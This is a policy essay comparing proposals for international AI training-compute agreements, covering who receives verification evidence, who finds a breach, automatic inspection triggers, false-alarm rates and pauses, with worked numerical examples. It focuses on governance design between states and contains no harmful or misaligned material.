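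Governments would also have to revise the design as new chips and training methods appeared, and by then they would know which countries' models were close to the limit. Small countries would find it as hard to spot a flaw in the code as in the IDC's criteria.

Keeping the evidence after the check would help. A developer could store its training records, while the verification body kept a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. If country B later doubted the result, the two sides could run a corrected program on the same records. B might also propose its own program, much as a state can ask the IDC to apply national screening criteria. Country A would have to agree to each new program, since a long series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. But B could still question the first answer without seeing A's model.

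## Who should decide that an AI agreement has been broken?

Once a verification body has a figure for a training run, or only a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to decide whether a state has broken the agreement. Researchers and campaigners have published several designs for AI agreements since 2025, and the designs differ on who decides. Some leave the decision to governments, as the test ban does. Others give it to an international body or a council of member states. A few try to make the early steps automatic, so that an inspection can start without an accusation from any government. None is an official draft, and most contain far more detail on collecting evidence than on judging it.

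### Reports for states to act on

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls for stopping training runs above a compute limit. As part of this, an international body would keep a registry of powerful AI chips, recording each chip's owner, location and declared use. Software would look for anomalies, such as a chip that suddenly reports from the wrong region. The body might have no enforcement power. It could issue "reputational or technical flags", and national regulators and chip suppliers would decide how to respond.

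This is the AI proposal closest to the test ban's division of labor, though a flag goes further than an IDC bulletin because it singles out one operator as suspicious. For chip-making equipment, Al Ramiah and colleagues would give the international body more power, letting it trigger penalties itself, including coordinated sanctions, if it found undeclared transfers.

Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should do the verifying. Their "verifier" could be a government or a third party, and they treat penalties as a separate step. But they do list what could follow if the evidence is unclear, from the mildest response to the most severe:

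1. Ask the state for clarification.
2. Investigate the site, company or staff in question more intensively.
3. Use more intrusive checks, which might eventually include reading the developer's code.
4. Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

An international staff could ask questions and inspect a site more closely without implying that anyone was guilty. A demand to switch off a country's data centers would be a serious act whatever the staff called it. A partial penalty makes sense only if somebody has already judged that the state probably or possibly broke the rules. An agreement that leaves judgment to states would therefore have to specify which of these steps the staff may take.

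### A council that makes the finding

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for any run above 10²². The treaty would have a permanent staff, called the Coalition Technical Body, and an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China.

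The Council decides whether a state has broken the agreement:

- A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
- If that fails, the concerned state can ask the Council to settle the matter. It can also request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.
- The Council must approve an inspection by consensus. The suspected state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and both states must have approved the team.
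- If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

The suspected state cannot escape by leaving the agreement, because withdrawal takes 12 months and requires it to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The articles on the Council, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside. The Council therefore cannot find the United States or China in breach unless that country agrees. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls the Council a possible "neutral arbitrator" and acknowledges that it may never have more than two members. The Council could perhaps be neutral in a dispute between two small countries, but not in one between the United States and China, which would matter most. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no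 single government can veto the Board's findings.

The two powers would not need the Council, however. The Technical Body must pass them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, and each runs its own verification effort. Article XII allows any member with "credible evidence" of an illegal attempt to build superintelligence to take Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, attacking data centers. The treaty's definitions broaden this right, because unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Credible evidence that a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations could therefore legally justify an attack without any finding by the Council. The Council would review the attack afterward, but an attacker with a seat on it could block any criticism.

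A council decides whether a smaller member has broken the treaty. The United States and China each judge the other's compliance for themselves, as states do under the test ban, but this treaty also permits them to use force.

An earlier draft treaty from MIRI gives international officials a larger role in gathering evidence than the November 2025 text does. Under Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the treaty's own agency could interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. In the later text, the United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. Each power gets evidence it can trust, but researchers in a third country would have to answer to two foreign governments.

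Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes a technical body closer to the IAEA. It would check how much compute a developer used, what kind of model it trained, whether it completed the required safety tests and what limits it declared on the model's use. If a developer failed to comply, the technical body would first require corrections and monitor it more closely. If the failure continued, the body would suspend the developer's certification, which would restrict its links to other computing infrastructure under the scheme. The technical body would refer serious or repeated violations to a "multilateral enforcement body", and states would apply any export controls themselves. Gomes does not specify who would sit on the enforcement body or how it would vote, although those choices would largely determine what happened when a powerful state was the suspect.

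### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari were among the researchers who studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties at a two-day event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other in 95% of cases, while an institution supplies the inspectors in 47% of cases under multilateral treaties. It concludes that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. The figures reflect what negotiators chose and don't measure how well the inspections worked.

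The inspectorate would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud computing and data that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically start an inspection. Governments could still request inspections, but the system would not depend on their requests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be and do not say who would judge what the inspectors found.

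They also expect states to keep using their own satellites and other national technical means. In their data, only bilateral treaties protect these tools from interference, so they believe a multilateral AI treaty that accommodated them would be novel. The test-ban treaty, which is not in force, already has such a clause.

Gomes lists four possible triggers for closer scrutiny: computing that does not match the declared work, a credible report from a third party, a missed report from the operator, and a training run above the agreed threshold. A missed report is the easiest trigger to defend, since anyone can check whether the report arrived.

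Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more drastic kind of trigger, built into the chips. Each chip would have a license for a fixed number of operations. It would then stop or slow down until its operator obtained a new license, so nobody would have to accuse the operator of a breach. They think a version that changes the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-funded opponent might defeat it. A developer might also split a large run into smaller ones that each stay within the limit. Someone would still have to issue the licenses, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a national regulator or a treaty body. The choice matters because a national regulator could renew the licenses for its own government's project.

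| Proposal | Who receives the evidence | Who finds a breach | Voting rule | What states can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, chip registry | An international body, which flags problems | National regulators | None for issuing flags | Restrict exports and access to technology |
| Baker and colleagues | A government or third party | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | The Technical Body, which passes everything to the United States and China | The Executive Council | Consensus | Impose sanctions; use force as a last resort |
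| Gomes | A body like the IAEA | That body at first; an enforcement body in serious cases | Not specified | Apply export controls |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new inspectorate | Not specified | No vote needed for a triggered inspection | Monitor with their own tools |

### Does staying silent protect the staff?

Leaving the accusation to governments did little to protect the IAEA's access in Iran, and it would protect an AI body's access even less if the body's own figure was clearly above the cap. It may also waste the main advantage of a neutral secretariat, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue is that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That advantage depends on how independent the staff are. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council appoints the head of the Technical Body for four years and can renew the term once. The Council acts by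 consensus, so anyone hoping for a second term would have to satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, which gives them further influence.

The pay gap could also threaten neutrality. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many capable inspectors would have worked for the companies they inspect or would hope to later, and an accused government would probably point this out.

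### Who would accuse a powerful state?

The case for automatic triggers rests on a claim by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that states have not requested challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. They name no cases, and the claim is hard to test because a government that decides not to accuse anyone leaves little evidence of that decision. Governments do sometimes confront powerful states. The United States accused China over the tremor of June 2020, and 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning. But the United States does not rely on China for protection, and the 45 states acted together. A government is more likely to be reluctant when it would be acting alone and depends on the suspect or the suspect's ally.

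Many governments would be in that position under an AI agreement. Gomes cites estimates by Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters, and China about 15%. He also cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. A country that rents its computing from American companies might fear losing access if it accused the United States.

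A government that alleges a breach also needs experts who understand the evidence. Without them, it would have to rely on someone else's judgment to accuse a great power. Hardware security researchers are best able to tell whether someone has tampered with a secure chip. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe had at least 200.

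A trigger means that no single government has to start the case. It does not make governments braver when they later vote on what the inspectors found, but they would at least have more evidence by then.

Scher and colleagues would concentrate the power to judge breaches in the United States and China. They argue that the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. These are good reasons to give both countries a large say over the limits, since neither would join otherwise, but weaker reasons to let each veto findings about itself.

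Gomes worries more about abuse. He wants several parties to sign any order that restricts chips remotely, every such order to be permanently recorded, and civil society groups to have the right to challenge orders before independent reviewers. These safeguards would make it harder for one power to shut down a competitor, but if a great power is one of the required signers, they would also make it harder to act against that power.

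### Can a decision come in time?

A nuclear explosion is over before anyone can report it, but a training run may last for weeks, so a quick decision could stop it. Scher and colleagues consider this essential. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

Their own procedure may be too slow. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example run at 40% utilization, they reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in

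10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. The suspected state has five days to explain itself. The timing is much less of a problem for small clusters. The draft lets states leave clusters unmonitored only if they have no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and at the same utilization those would need about five years to reach the limit. The race is therefore mainly at large sites, which monitors should already be watching if the state has declared them.

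At those sites the Technical Body has a quicker option, which is to order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior. Unlike a finding of breach, a pause doesn't require anyone to call the state a violator, and the staff can lift it if they were wrong. But under this draft any Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States or China could cancel a pause of its own run.

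Faster monitoring would not help much by itself. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier could check declarations every few days instead of every few months, though the cost would rise roughly in proportion. But they doubt that saving a few hours is worth much if governments then deliberate for days.

### How many false alarms?

Automatic triggers save time, but they will sometimes send inspectors to honest sites. Suppose country A has 300 monitored sites, the verification body checks each one daily, and an honest site sets off the trigger on one day in 1,000. The number of false alarms in a year is

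300 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 110.

If A also commits two real violations and the trigger catches both, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year. If every alarm led to an inspection, A would reach that limit in about ten weeks.

The body could require two signals, such as unusual power use and unusual network traffic. If each gives a false alarm at a given site on one day in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the false alarms will coincide at the same site only about once in nine years across all 300 sites. But if each signal catches 90% of real violations, requiring both catches only 81%. The errors may not be independent, since one software update could disturb power use and traffic at hundreds of sites on the same day.

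Developers who knew the trigger's exact setting could also stay just below it. But if the staff kept the setting secret, governments would have to trust them not to make it stricter for some countries than for others. A state planning a violation could also set off alarms with harmless activity for months, until the inspectors were overstretched and other members had lost patience.

An inspection takes up an honest developer's time and may expose its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in this burden, because it gives developers a reason to keep clear records and avoid closer investigation. The burden is fair if better records would have prevented the alarm, but not if the trigger was badly designed.

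### One data center under three designs

Suppose now that country A is a great power with many allies and customers. The agreement caps each training run at 10²⁵ operations. A declares a 30-day run on 10,000 chips that will use 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations. On day 25, the verification body estimates from its sensors that the chips have already performed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, give or take 0.1 × 10²⁵. A replies that it has also been using the chips to answer users' questions and that training accounts for much less than the total. Country B is A's main rival, and country C rents most of its computing from companies in A.

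**The body reports, and states decide.** Every member receives the figure on day 25. B announces that A has broken the agreement and stops selling it chip-making equipment. C has nobody who can assess the sensor data, and its government says nothing. Most other governments wait to see what the rest do, and the run finishes on day 30. The process stalls after the report because no government has to decide. B's accusation rests on a figure that everyone has seen, but A can still dismiss it as a rival's attack.

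**A council makes the finding.** Under the rules of Scher and colleagues, with A and B as the only Council members, B asks for an explanation on day 25. A may wait until day 30 to answer, when the run is already over. B requests an inspection, and A vetoes it. B can then do nothing or act alone, possibly with sabotage or force. If B attacks, A cannot get the Council to condemn it, because B also has a veto.

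A larger council would stall at a different point. Under the test ban's rule for a council of 51, C and 17 other governments could block the finding by abstaining. Under the IAEA Board's usual rule, their abstentions would not count, and the council might pass a finding within a few weeks. A would have finished its model by then, and the members would still have to agree on what to do about the finding and the model.

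**A trigger starts an inspection.** The estimate passes the cap, so inspectors set out without waiting for B or C. If A has to let them in within 24 hours, they can reach the data center on day 26 and compare its records with A's explanation. Of the three designs, only this one could produce new evidence before the run ends.

A can still turn the inspectors away. But any government can understand a refusal, even if it has no AI experts, and Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. If A lets the inspectors in and they confirm the figure, someone must still decide whether A broke the agreement, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say who. The case would have to go to a council or back to the governments that were reluctant to speak, though with better evidence.

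Licensed chips might have stopped A earlier. If A had licenses for the declared 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the chips would have used them up around day 18, and A would have had to request more. This assumes A could not disable the counter, but a great power would have the best engineers for disabling it.

### Combining the designs

These designs fail at different points, so negotiators could combine parts of them. The body might begin by publishing a numerical score for each run, as the IDC does for seismic events. If its measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the margin of 0.1 × 10²⁵ is one standard deviation, A's figure of 1.1 × 10²⁵ gives an 84% probability that the total exceeded the cap, and an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would give 98%. Members could agree in advance that a score above 50% would prompt a question and one above 80% an inspection.

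The score would cover only measurement errors. It could not show whether A's chips were answering users' questions, as A claims, so it is better suited to triggering an inspection than to replacing a finding.

Scores would also reveal patterns in cases that look harmless one at a time. Suppose a state makes five runs, each with a 30% chance of having broken the cap. None looks like a violation by itself, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one broke the cap is

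1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter states from exploiting a series of unclear cases. Governments may find it hard to accept a penalty for a run that probably complied, but they might agree more readily to extra inspections after several doubtful scores.

**An inspection could go ahead unless members vote it down**, which is the rule the United States first wanted for the test ban. A high score would start the inspection, and the council would have a day to stop it by a vote of a majority of all its members. On a council of 51, A would need 26 governments to vote against the inspection. C could abstain to avoid offending A, but its abstention would no longer help A. Members could also cancel an obvious false alarm, such as one caused by a software update that set off the trigger at 200 sites.

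On a council of two, the inspection would go ahead unless both A and B voted to stop it. Each would lose its power to block inspectors and gain the power to send them to the other. Whether a great power would sign depends on whether it fears a rival's secret training run more than foreign inspectors in its own data centers.

A short pause could keep the run from finishing while the inspectors work. The staff might have the power to stop a run for seven days, with no veto for the accused state. The pause would then end unless the council extended it. One calculation by Baker and colleagues uses a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price, stopping 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $3.4 million, and the members could compensate A if the staff turned out to be wrong. Mistakenly pausing all of A's data centers would cost far more, so the power should cover only the suspected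 run. If A was competing with B to release a model, it might also object to the delay more than to the cost.

Members could also have **a duty to respond**. The agreement might give every government ten days to say that it sees a breach, sees none or lacks the evidence to decide, and to explain why. This would end the silence, but governments in C's position would probably all say that they lacked the evidence. It would achieve more to require the accused state, A, to account for the extra operations with records by a fixed date. Failing to do so would itself be a breach, much as Iran's failure to explain its uranium particles was. Members could then find a breach without proving what the chips had computed. For this to be fair, the agreement would have to let A answer through a confidential check, so that A would not have to give away its model to avoid a finding of breach.

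Smaller states would still need help judging A's answer, and they could **share analysts**. Gomes proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur, to verify compliance and handle disputes. Groups of countries would also pool their experts, as they do in the regional organizations that distribute Internet addresses. The cost looks manageable. Ten senior engineers at $500,000 a year would cost $5 million, or $250,000 for each of 20 countries, which is about what two or three arms control inspectors earn.

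Access to the data would be harder to arrange than funding. Scher and colleagues would guarantee the complete data only to the United States and China, and A would resist giving it to experts chosen by 20 other governments. Those experts might not need A's model or code, since they could learn a good deal from the sensor readings, the design of the confidential check and the staff's calculation of the margin of error. If they found the figure sound, C could cite its own region's experts when it voted, instead of taking B's word against A's.
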